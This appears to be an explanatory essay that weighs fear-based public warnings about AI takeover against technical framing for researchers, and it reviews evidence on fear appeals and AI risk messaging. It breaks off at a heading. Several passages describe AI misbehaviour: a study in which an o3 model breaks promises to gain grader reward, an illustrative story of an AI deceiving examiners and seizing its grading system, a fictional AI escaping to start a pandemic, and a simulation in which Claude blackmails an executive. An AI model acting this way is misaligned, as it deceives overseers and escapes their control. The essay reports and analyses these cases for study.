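# Fear-based public messages about AI risk and technical framing for researchers

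## The claim about two audiences and what it assumes

AI risk covers the harm that artificial intelligence (AI) does or might do. Immediate harms, such as bias, misinformation, job loss and harm to children, are already happening or will happen soon. Existential risk is the risk that humanity goes extinct or is permanently and severely disempowered. Much of the worry about it concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Developers train a modern AI system by rewarding the outputs they like, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and the finished system may pursue something that only resembled the intended goal during training. A takeover scenario describes a future in which AI systems escape human control and disempower or kill humanity.

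People who warn about AI risk speak to two audiences, the public (including legislators) and practitioners (anyone who does machine-learning research or engineering for a living, whether or not they work on safety). Campaigning nonprofits write open letters for newspapers, authors write books for general readers, and company heads testify to legislators. Sam Altman of OpenAI told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that the technology could go “quite wrong” (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). Researchers mostly write for each other, though some also address the public. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers.

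A common view is that laypeople and the people who build AI need different messages about AI risk. On this view, takeover scenarios move laypeople but put off or distract the people who build AI, who respond better to technical framing, which presents AI risk as definite research problems with methods, measurements and links to existing systems. This view combines several claims, each of which could be false.

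### How the dramatic message took shape

The imagery predates the campaigns. For *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, Chubb, Reed and Cowling (2022) interviewed 25 scholars of AI and its possible futures in the summer of 2020. The interviewees said that public stories about AI tend to extremes, presenting it either as a cure for every problem or as a threat. In the threatening stories, AI outgrows human intelligence and takes over, or it endangers people's jobs and safety. Chubb and colleagues add that news media perpetuate an image of “scary robots” and that film-makers use eerie music to suggest an uprising. All 25 interviewees thought the polarisation unhelpful. However, the study reports experts' impressions of the stories and did not measure their effects on audiences.

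After OpenAI launched its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, journalists linked AI more closely to danger. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites, covering six months on either side of the launch. Attention to AI rose tenfold, and experts and political leaders became more central to the coverage. The articles end on 31 May 2023, so almost all of this shift came before the best-known warning of the period, published on 30 May.

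The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, wrote that warning as a single sentence: “Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ...” More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, including Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not, as the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) acknowledges.

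Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Roose that the statement was deliberately short. Experts who disagreed about the dangers and remedies could all sign 22 words, whereas a list of 30 interventions would have weakened the message. The Center first showed the text to a few prominent researchers, and it then reached the big laboratories, where some employees signed. The preamble to the *Statement on AI Risk* gives its purpose as making severe concerns easier to voice and letting everyone see how many experts shared them. In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, the organisers also hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of opinions people can express without seeming extreme.

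The famous sentence ranks the risk of extinction, but it contains no takeover scenario or other account of how extinction would happen, and it proposes no way to prevent it. The most prominent public warning was also in part a message from practitioners to other practitioners. Hendrycks complained to Roose of a misconception, “even in the A.I. community”, that only a handful of people were worried, and called the letter a “coming-out” for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private. A week later, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* said that misinformation, bias, cyberattacks and weaponisation needed attention too, and that one remedy, such as legal liability for developers, could help against several of these risks.

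*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025, supplied the missing story. It was written by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the co-founder and the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) lays out the reasoning. Engineers grow AI systems rather than craft them. An automated procedure adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the system will behave. A system trained to succeed also comes to act as though it wants things, and those wants may not match the ones its makers rewarded. Similarly, evolution favoured humans who found energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and contains no energy. An AI with strange goals could harm people without hating them, just as humans clear orangutans'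 forests without bearing them any ill will.

Yudkowsky and Soares use chess to argue that a superintelligence (a system that outthinks humanity as a whole) would win a conflict with humans. They point out that anybody can predict that the chess program Stockfish will beat a human, even without being able to predict its moves. They conclude that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, then “everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die”. They want an international treaty to stop the work.

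Yudkowsky and Soares spend three chapters on the story of a fictional AI called Sable, which steals a copy of itself, gets into biological laboratories, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and covers the planet in power plants. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) found their argument vivid but incomplete because it had not settled how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what would happen before a superhuman system existed. Kraus objected that evolution, unlike AI development, had no engineers who could pause it and run tests. Kraus also found the humans in Sable's world oddly passive, since they do no real safety testing, pass no meaningful regulation, and never suspect an AI of causing a plague that lasts for years. Kraus still thought a small chance of extinction was arguably too high.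 Public warnings about AI risk were still appearing in September 2026.

### What a frame is

By one of many definitions, a frame is the choice of what to stress in a message about an issue, and that choice can change how people judge the issue. Druckman (2001) noted that scholars in a dozen fields use the word but rarely define it precisely or consistently. The relevant distinction in the dispute over AI messages is between equivalence framing and emphasis framing.

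Equivalence framing presents the same facts in different words. *Effects of News Frames on Perceived Risk, Emotions, and Learning* describes the classic case, an experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky about a disease outbreak. Participants were much more likely to choose a programme when it was described by the number of people certain to live than when it was described by the number certain to die. Changing the units can have a similar effect. In an example adapted from *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, a politician can say that 100 families lose their homes each day or that 36,500 do each year.

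Emphasis framing selects different facts for each version of a message. Each version may be true, but a reader of one learns things that a reader of the other does not. *Framing Inequality as Advantage versus Disadvantage* defines framing narrowly partly because emphasis frames add information and persuasion, so an experimenter can't simply attribute an effect to the wording alone. Terminology also varies. According to *Framing social policy preferences*, a review of research on attitudes to welfare, some researchers call a treatment “framing” where others call a very similar one “priming” or “information”.

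If a researcher's p(doom), the probability they put on AI causing human extinction or lasting disempowerment, is 5 percent, a journalist could report a 5 percent chance of catastrophe or a 95 percent chance of avoiding it. That would be equivalence framing. A campaigner choosing between a takeover scenario and a research problem is using at least emphasis framing, because the two messages differ in content. The usual definition of emphasis framing assumes that both versions are equally true, but a takeover scenario is largely a forecast that nobody can yet check, so the choice often goes beyond emphasis framing.

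### One finding, told twice

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., July 2026) illustrates the difference. It studied models trained with reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training pushes the model towards higher scores. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, wanted to know whether such a model does what its developers intend or what it believes the grader rewards. The two usually look identical because the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

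To separate what the grader rewards from what OpenAI's leadership wants, the researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a single training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. The documents covered only what each party rewards, not how AI systems behave, so simple imitation would not explain a difference between the copies. Each copy then got a programming job that it could finish only with a certain editing tool, which it had to promise a supervisor not to use.

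The late version broke its promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader wanted the task done and 9% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

Here is an illustrative technical version of the finding:

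> During one reinforcement-learning run, a model's honesty depended increasingly on what it believed its grader rewarded. The gap in promise-breaking between opposite beliefs about the grader rose from 16 to 78 points. The run had no safety training and the tasks were short. Developers should measure this dependence during training.

And here is a takeover story built on the same experiment:

> A company trained an AI by grading its work, and the AI learned to pursue high grades. It lied when it thought lying would earn them. Its successors will be smarter than any examiner. One of them will pass every test, wait until nobody can correct it, seize the grading system, and then get rid of humans, because only they could take the system back.

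The table separates what each version asserts.

| Proposition | Technical version | Takeover story | Standing in the research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about the grader change how honest the model is | Yes | Yes | Measured |
| The effect grew during training | Yes | Only implied | Measured |
| The evidence is one run, without safety training, on short tasks | Yes | No | Stated by Højmark and colleagues |
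| Developers should measure the effect during training | Yes | No | Recommended by Højmark and colleagues |
| The model wants reward for its own sake | No | Yes | Left open |
| Later models will outthink every examiner | No | Yes | Not tested |
| A misaligned model will pass every test | No | Yes | Raised as a limiting case |
| It will seize the process that rewards it | No | Yes | One sentence: it “may” try, “in the limit” |
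| The attempt will succeed | No | Yes | Not tested |
| Humanity dies or loses control for good | No | Yes | Not tested |

The last six propositions appear only in the story, and most of them fall under the questions that Kraus called unsettled. The story also leaves out the limits of the evidence and the one thing a reader could do about it. Readers' reactions to the story may have little to do with its tone. A machine-learning researcher may dislike it because they doubt one of the six propositions, and a lay reader may be frightened because they have come to believe all six.

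The technical version is also selective, since it gives only the numbers and leaves out why the researchers thought the experiment was worth running. In their shorter account of *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) expect reward-seeking to grow as companies scale up reinforcement learning, and warn that it could make good scores on safety tests uninformative.

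### The five premises

Written out, the common view comes to this:

1. Takeover scenarios raise public belief in existential risk and worry about it.
2. Worry becomes action. Worried people rank AI higher among the problems they think important (salience), and then sign, write to legislators, march or vote (mobilisation).
3. The same scenarios repel or distract practitioners.
4. Technical framing recruits practitioners into safety work.
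5. Speakers can keep the two messages apart.

The advice to tell the public one thing and researchers another depends on all five premises. If premise 1 or premise 2 is false, the scenarios have no political benefit. If premise 3 is false, there is no reason to leave the scenarios out when addressing researchers, and if premise 4 is false, giving researchers research problems instead has no benefit.

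Premise 3 also combines two complaints. The first is that takeover talk repels researchers, who think it is silly and want nothing to do with the field. The second is the distraction hypothesis, the claim that talk of existential risk draws attention or effort away from immediate harms. Evidence for one is not evidence for the other, because a researcher could find the talk silly and lose no time over it, or find it gripping and abandon work on bias. The scholars whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed were worried about the public's attention, which is a separate issue.

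The usual example of the technical framing in premise 4 is the 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Some of the support for the premise comes from interviews. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) cites Vael Gates, who interviewed around 100 AI experts in 2022 and reported that machine-learning researchers prefer material that is more technical, less philosophical, aimed at machine-learning readers and written by machine-learning researchers. Gates reported these preferences together, so the author's standing may matter as much as the framing, and liking an article is very different from changing jobs.

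Premise 5 seems the weakest at first glance. Practitioners read newspapers, and the extinction statement reached them, as intended. Technical work also reaches the public, since anyone can turn a published experiment into a takeover story in four sentences. If practitioners hear the public message anyway, careful wording in technical papers won't prevent any damage premise 3 predicts.

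## How fear persuades and when it fails

Premises 1 and 2 both assume that fear persuades people. Psychologists have tested this since the 1950s, mostly with messages about health. A fear appeal is a message that tries to persuade by describing a threat, usually along with an action that would reduce it. Efficacy is the belief that the recommended action works and that one is able to take it. Takeover scenarios describe a serious threat but usually give people very little sense of efficacy, so their effect depends heavily on what frightened people do when they can't see a remedy.

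### The extended parallel process model

Kim Witte, a communication researcher, proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992, in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals*, partly to explain why some fear appeals fail. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, then applied it to environmental and technological risks. In the model, a person who meets a frightening message goes through three steps:

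1. They appraise the threat, which means its severity (how bad the harm would be) and their own susceptibility (how likely it is to reach them). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they ignore the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, they appraise efficacy. Response efficacy is the belief that the recommended action would work, and self-efficacy is the belief that they could carry it out. If the message covers neither, they fall back on experience and what they already believe.
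3. They weigh efficacy against threat. If efficacy is greater, they control the danger by changing their attitudes, plans or behaviour. If the threat is greater, they control their fear instead. They avoid the subject, play the danger down or decide that somebody is manipulating them.

Witte calls the point where threat starts to exceed efficacy the critical point. People who trust the remedy never reach it, so a scarier message makes them more likely to act. People who see no remedy reach it immediately. For people in between, more threat helps until they reach the critical point, when they stop trying to reduce the danger and start managing their fear.

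Warnings about radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and causes lung cancer, failed at the first step. In 1988, US health officials urged most households to test for it. The tests were cheap and simple, but few people reacted, because they assumed that their own homes had less radon than average. Government messages about nuclear power failed at the second step. After the Chernobyl accident, European governments addressed the threat, trying to reassure people that their own reactors were safe, but many people were more concerned with efficacy. In a poll near two French nuclear sites, 40% of people wanted to know how the authorities would protect them in an accident, while only 11% wanted information about the risk of one.

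### Two takeover messages

Suppose a message tells readers that AI may kill everyone but doesn't recommend any action. The threat could hardly be more severe, but readers may doubt that they are susceptible to it. Those who think the scenario is impossible, or a century away, will ignore the message, as householders ignored radon. Those who believe it will wonder what can be done. Since the message doesn't tell them, they will rely on what they already think about their influence over technology companies, and most people probably think they have little. The model predicts that they will stop reading about AI, decide that the experts exaggerate, or conclude that the companies are talking up their own product.

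Suppose the message also asks readers to phone their senator this week about a named bill requiring outside audits of the largest AI models. Self-efficacy is high, since the call takes a few minutes. Response efficacy is much lower, because one call rarely decides a vote, audits might miss a dangerous system, and the law would not bind developers abroad. If the threat is extinction and the remedy is a phone call, a reader could easily still pass the critical point. The international treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares call for has high response efficacy in their view, but low self-efficacy, since no reader can sign one.

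The model also fits political campaigns awkwardly. Witte developed it for things like condoms and sunscreen, which protect the person who uses them. Witte lists angry protest alongside denial as ways that neighbours of a nuclear reactor might control their fear, but campaigners who want people to march would count angry protest as a success.

### What the experiments found

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles containing 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each experiment compared people who received a frightening message with people who received a milder one, a neutral one or none. The team averaged the outcomes, which were attitudes, intentions and behaviour, into one score per sample. The average effect was small but real, with the frightened group moving 0.29 standard deviations further in the direction the message recommended (d = 0.29).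 If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the frightened group was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group.

| Type of fear appeal | Average effect (d) | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.29 | 248 |
| Includes an efficacy statement | 0.43 | 92 |
| No efficacy statement | 0.21 | 154 |
| Stresses severity and susceptibility | 0.39 | 78 |
| Stresses severity only | 0.23 | 125 |
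| Recommends a one-time action | 0.43 | 82 |
| Recommends a repeated action | 0.21 | 166 |

Fear appeals with an efficacy statement were about twice as effective as those without one, but those without one still worked on average, contrary to a common reading of Witte's model. ORAU's *Extended Parallel Processing Model (EPPM)*, a summary for health communicators, warns that fear appeals can backfire if they don't explain how to reduce the risk. Tannenbaum and colleagues looked for backfire across different types of message, recommended action and audience, and found none.

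That result concerns averages, and fear appeals have backfired in individual experiments. *Misinformation lingers in memory* describes one by Nyhan and colleagues in which pictures of sick children strengthened the false belief that vaccines cause autism. Tannenbaum and colleagues' own database includes an experiment by Smalec and Klingle on seeking help for bulimia. The fear appeal had an effect of 1.40 when it described asking for help as easy and -0.60 when it described it as hard. Each figure comes from only 22 people, so neither is precise.

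Response efficacy, the belief that an action works, seems to matter more than self-efficacy, the belief that one can take it. *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals* (Bigsby and Albarracín, 2022) pooled 158 comparisons, many of them from the earlier meta-analysis, and looked only at intentions and behaviour. Fear appeals that said the recommended action works had an average effect of 0.35, against 0.18 for those that did not mention whether it works. Telling people that they could take the action made no detectable difference (0.29 with the information and 0.31 without). If the same holds for AI, a campaign would gain more by showing that emails to legislators have changed something than by making them easier to send.

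Bigsby and Albarracín also separated messages that didn't mention efficacy from messages that undermined it. Fear appeals that described the recommended action as difficult had an average effect of 0.09, which was indistinguishable from zero. Those that described it as ineffective still had an average effect of 0.23, so the pattern isn't consistent. The distinction matters for takeover scenarios because many of them portray resistance as hopeless, with a superintelligence that outwits every human response. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that resistance is hopeless only after somebody builds the system, which is why they want to stop beforehand, but readers have to distinguish resisting a superintelligence from preventing one.

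Some psychologists think the pooled averages overstate how well fear appeals work. *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* summarises the dispute, in which Kok and colleagues argued in 2018 that fear appeals work only in very rare cases. Much of the disagreement is about which experiments count. Bigsby and Albarracín report that an earlier and much stricter meta-analysis by Peters, Ruiter and Kok covered only eight comparisons, all measuring behaviour, and found an average effect of 0.11 that could have been due to chance. Studies often don't measure behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear appeals generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

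The meta-analysis by Tannenbaum and colleagues has limits that matter for AI. Participants were on average 23 years old, more than half of the samples were university students, and about four in five samples concerned health. The table compares results from different experiments, so something other than the efficacy statement may explain part of the gap. Only 71 of the 248 samples included a measure of how afraid people felt. In the 21 samples with at least three levels of fear, the most frightening message did no better than the moderate one (d = -0.05), though the uncertainty was large. This is weak evidence, but it does not support the idea that making a frightening message more frightening helps a campaign.

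### Reminders of death

Terror management theory offers a different reason to expect takeover scenarios to fail to persuade. According to the theory, awareness of death causes anxiety, which people ward off by defending their self-esteem and cultural worldview. Immediately after a reminder of death, they may argue the threat away. Later, when they are no longer thinking about death, they hold more tightly to the values and groups that make their lives feel meaningful. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) use the theory in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* to argue that most people will dismiss warnings of extinction.

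In a 1994 experiment, participants wrote about either their own death or watching television. They then judged two essay writers, one who praised the United States and one who criticised it. Those who had written about death favoured the pro-American writer more strongly. Hundreds of later studies reported similar effects.

The effect has since done badly in large replications. Klein, Cook and colleagues (2022), in *Many Labs 4*, repeated the 1994 experiment in many laboratories, some with advice from the original researchers and some without. The 2019 preprint, which covered 21 laboratories and 2,220 participants, found no effect under any condition. The team concluded that either the original finding was a false positive or the conditions it needs are unknown or no longer exist. *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures* reports two more failures, with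 101 participants in Norway and 784 in the United States. By 2025, Chen and colleagues had collected more than 800 studies of the effect for a review of publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results and omit null ones. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025), a methodologist's commentary, suggested that the review might discredit the theory for good.

*Registered Replication Report* (Rife, 2025) supports one part of the theory. In a test with 3,447 participants in 22 laboratories, reminders of death made people think about death, especially straight afterwards. The next step in the theory, that thinking about death makes people defensive, has weaker support.

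Tannenbaum and colleagues' database of fear appeals allows a more direct test, since 89 of its samples used messages that mentioned death. The theory implies that mentioning death should weaken a message that asks people to give up something they are proud of, such as a tan. The average effects were in that direction (-0.11 with death mentioned and 0.48 without), but the second figure comes from only six samples and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Tannenbaum and colleagues counted the prediction as unsupported.

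Even if the 1994 effect were real, it would not clearly predict how people react to a takeover scenario, because the participants were defending their country against a critic, not responding to a warning. After a reminder of death, someone whose worldview includes faith in technological progress might dismiss the danger from AI, while someone who already distrusts big technology companies might believe in it more firmly. Terror management theory is therefore a poor reason to avoid talking about extinction. There is much better evidence for the problem of efficacy.

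### A film about nuclear war

Warnings about nuclear war are probably the closest precedent for a message about extinction. On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC showed *The Day After*, a film in which nuclear missiles destroy Kansas City and the survivors sicken and die. About 100 million people watched. Trippenbach and colleagues count it among the films that made an issue more salient and mobilised the public, citing a 1989 study by Schofield and Pavelchak.

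The 1983 film about nuclear war is hard to reconcile with Trippenbach and colleagues' use of terror management theory. If the theory applies, a film about mass death should have triggered the same defences as a warning about AI. They reply that nuclear war was not remote from people's experience in 1983, since everyone had seen pictures of Hiroshima and millions remembered bombed cities. This could explain why the threat felt real, but not why the film's reminders of death did no harm.

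The film's effect is also difficult to isolate. People chose whether to watch, so viewers and non-viewers may have differed beforehand, and weeks of publicity reached both. Frightened viewers could immediately join a large existing movement for a freeze on nuclear weapons, which supplied some of the efficacy that the film lacked. If *The Day After* did succeed, its success better supports pairing a frightening story with an organised campaign than telling the story alone.

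### Sharing and effort in the climate experiment

The data on climate messaging are better. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 interventions or to a control group that read a passage of literature. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a climate fact on social media, and effort on a tedious number-checking task. Participants could complete up to eight pages of the task, and the researchers paid to have a tree planted for each one.

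Most effects were small. The most effective intervention for belief raised it by 2.3 points on a 100-point scale. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6 points. An intervention designed to cause negative emotions increased sharing by 12.1%, more than any other. However, it also appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted, and it lowered support for climate policy among people who doubted climate change.

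Tree planting may have fallen because participants ran out of patience, since the interventions that reduced it were also the ones that took longest. When Vlasceanu and colleagues adjusted for time spent, five interventions increased tree planting. The negative-emotion one was not among them, and some of the harmful effects remained. So the experiment gives fairly good evidence that bad news spreads, weaker evidence that it makes people work less, and little sign that it makes them work harder.

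Number-checking is also an odd proxy for political action. *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues, 2026) measured political action more directly, testing 17 interventions on 31,324 US residents. Its outcomes included joining climate groups, committing to attend demonstrations, and writing a letter to a representative, which the researchers delivered. The most consistently effective intervention described successful climate campaigns and the good feelings that come from taking part. It raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points, but because it combined the two themes, it is unclear how much each contributed. Still, the result suggests that people can feel able to achieve something as a group even when they would achieve nothing alone, and a campaign about AI would need that kind of efficacy.

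### Where AI takeover differs

Nobody has seen an AI system overthrow a government, whereas smokers know people who have died of lung cancer, and viewers in 1983 knew what an atomic bomb had done to a city. This lack of precedent could make the threat feel unreal, but it could also make people easier to persuade, because they have no experience to weigh against the message. Tannenbaum and colleagues' database includes a 1974 experiment by Smart and Fejer, in which a fear appeal about marijuana had almost no effect on people who didn't use it (-0.05) and a slightly negative effect on people who did (-0.17). A fear appeal about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66. Lack of precedent therefore makes the reaction to takeover scenarios harder to predict, without clearly making it weaker.

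The lack of a personal remedy is a more serious obstacle. Nearly all of the fear appeals in these meta-analyses recommended an action that would protect the person who took it, such as getting a vaccine or wearing a seat belt. The remedies for AI takeover are laws, treaties and changes inside companies, which would protect everyone or no one, so each person can leave the work to others. Messages about shared problems have had modest effects at best. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.55 for cancer but 0.06 in 11 comparisons on environmental and social topics. Tannenbaum and colleagues, using a somewhat different set of studies, found 0.24 for such topics, with a margin of error that extended almost to zero. Either figure is probably a better starting guess for AI than the overall averages.

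Experts also disagree about the probability of takeover, whereas no serious scientist doubts that smoking kills. Participants in a typical fear-appeal experiment read one message and no rebuttal, but people who hear that AI may end humanity will soon hear a well-qualified researcher call this nonsense, and they can believe the more comforting expert. In the 63-country climate experiment, average belief in climate change was already about 86 on the 100-point scale, so most participants did not need convincing that the problem was real.

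The dispute also makes Witte's model harder to apply. When a smoker says cigarettes are harmless, a psychologist can reasonably attribute that to fear. But someone who says AI takeover is unlikely may be frightened, or may have examined the arguments and found them weak. An experimenter who records every such answer as denial assumes that the warning is correct.

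## What warnings of AI takeover do to public beliefs

Premise 1 is that takeover scenarios raise public belief in existential risk and worry about it. Several teams have tested this directly since 2020, and their results mostly support it. People who have just read or watched a warning usually rate the danger somewhat higher than they did before, or higher than people who did not see it. But the effect is modest in the largest experiments, and no team reports checking whether it lasted.

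### How far beliefs move

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest test, three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. All participants lived in the United States except 1,500 Britons in Study 2. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, preregistered the experiments, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting any data.

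The researchers divided participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as an existential risk. Another read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits on some or all of three measures: how capable AI is of producing each outcome, how likely the outcome is within ten years, and how great its impact would be if it happened.

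The existential headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3, on a scale from 1 to 5. Study 3 also measured this on a scale from 1 to 10, where ratings rose by 0.31 points. That increase is about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

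Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely it was that AI “will cause or be capable of causing” a harm. This is an awkward measure of belief, because a reader could easily think AI capable of killing everyone without expecting it to. They noticed the problem after Study 1, so they added separate questions about likelihood and impact, but the effects they report on existential risk all come from the capability question. Their experiments therefore give good evidence that headlines make the danger seem more possible, but much less evidence that headlines make people think it more likely to happen.

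A single sentence may be too little to change opinions. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment within a nationally representative survey of 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Some respondents read a sentence saying that AI brings dangers, will disrupt lives and “could spell the end of humanity”. Others read one saying that it can improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, and the rest read both sentences or neither. The team combined answers to questions about developing, funding and banning AI into a support score from 0 to 4.

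Support averaged 2.41 after the warning, 2.59 after the promise and 2.50 after neither. Only the difference between the warning and the promise was statistically significant, and it was small. Some respondents also saw pictures of murderous film AIs, including a Terminator robot. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw them with the warning. Bingaman and colleagues measured support for AI, not belief in extinction, so their result bears on premise 1 only indirectly. The survey also took place more than two years before ChatGPT launched, when many people knew AI mainly from films and voice assistants.

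Whole articles have clearer effects. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, summarises a University of Oxford master's dissertation in which 1,200 Americans read one of three articles or, in the control group, none of them. Each article explained that AI might cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. The fearful article described only the risks, the hopeful one stressed efforts to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

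The fearful article raised perceived existential risk the most, followed by the mixed one and then the hopeful one. Of those who read the fearful article, 9% rated the risk as extremely high, compared with 2% of the control group. The fearful article also cut the share who rated the risk as extremely low to a third of the control group's. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which partly offset the fear's effect. Support for a federal AI regulator rose after all three articles and was highest after the hopeful one, although the differences between the articles could have been due to chance. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's performance partly to readers' greater confidence that regulation would work, which Witte calls response efficacy.

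The dissertation used only one article for each tone, so something besides tone may explain the differences, as a commenter pointed out. Its analysis of fear and credibility also relies on what readers said they felt, and the experiment could not assign those feelings at random. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without robust hypotheses.

In the most recent experiment, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave 97 Americans a still longer text, a “Doomsday” packet of seven or eight pages. It contained excerpts from an overview of catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a newspaper report of Hinton's departure from Google, and an account by the AI company Anthropic of simulations in which its model Claude blackmailed an executive. Everyone counted in the results had passed a reading test on the packet.

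Afterwards, participants judged AI's effect on society more negatively. Hou and colleagues found that their data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinion had shifted than if it had not, a ratio called a Bayes factor. Participants also lost confidence in safety testing, with a Bayes factor of 37. The packet did not noticeably change their views on who is responsible when AI causes harm, or on whether AI will replace workers.

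The result on loss of human control, the topic closest to a takeover scenario, was inconclusive, possibly because the questions changed. Before reading the packet, participants rated fairly mild statements, such as that humans may rely too much on AI for important decisions. Afterward, they rated harsher ones, such as that humans may be unable to turn advanced AI off. Someone could become more worried and still agree less with the harsher statements than with the earlier ones. The questions about safety testing also changed, so that result is also less reliable. The question about AI's effect on society stayed the same, so it provides the best evidence that the packet worked.

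The experiment's main purpose was to test style. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of AI that described the systems either in human terms, as things that think and decide, or as tools or mechanisms. The wording had almost no effect on opinions. Hou and colleagues conclude that readers may respond more to the substance of a text than to its language. If that also holds for warnings, replacing “the AI wants” with “the AI is optimised for” would leave most of a takeover scenario's effect intact, because readers would still learn that the system might kill them.

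### Whether existential worries crowd out others

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments mainly to test the distraction hypothesis. If it holds for individual opinion, people who read about extinction should become less concerned about bias, misinformation and job losses. The table gives the effects of the headlines about existential risk. An asterisk marks those that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

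| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability of existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28* | not asked | +0.25* |
| Capability of existential harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.31 |
| Capability of immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18* | not asked | +0.12 |
| Capability of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
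| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | not asked | -0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of the effects on immediate harms are positive, so if anything, reading about extinction made people slightly more concerned about them. The exception is in Study 2, where ratings of how much immediate harms would matter fell by 0.42 points. The corrected p-value was 0.051, too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to dismiss the fall on that ground alone. Study 3 gives a stronger reason for doubt, because it used the same question with a larger sample and found a slight rise. Based on the p-value for that rise, a true fall of more than about 0.2 points would be hard to reconcile with Study 3, but a smaller one is possible.

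Participants in every group, including those who had just read about extinction, thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and more likely to do so. They rated the potential impact of the two about equally. The University of Zurich's press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, led with this finding. The likelihood question covered only the next ten years, which may explain part of the gap. Someone who expected AI to escape human control in 2050 would have had to give existential harm a low likelihood rating.

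The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction hypothesis, in which each reader has a fixed amount of concern, so worrying about extinction leaves less for other harms. But *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the online forum LessWrong, goes too far in concluding from the study that the claim of distraction “simply is not true”. Critics who say that talk of extinction distracts are often thinking of institutions, where a trade-off could appear even if it never appears in anyone's ratings. A survey participant can rate every harm at nine out of ten, but a newspaper can't put every story on its front page, and a legislature has time for only a few bills.

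A forced choice would also have been a stricter test of individual opinion. Studies 1 and 2 included a ranking exercise and a petition, but the published article's test of the distraction hypothesis uses only ratings.

### Asking the same question twice

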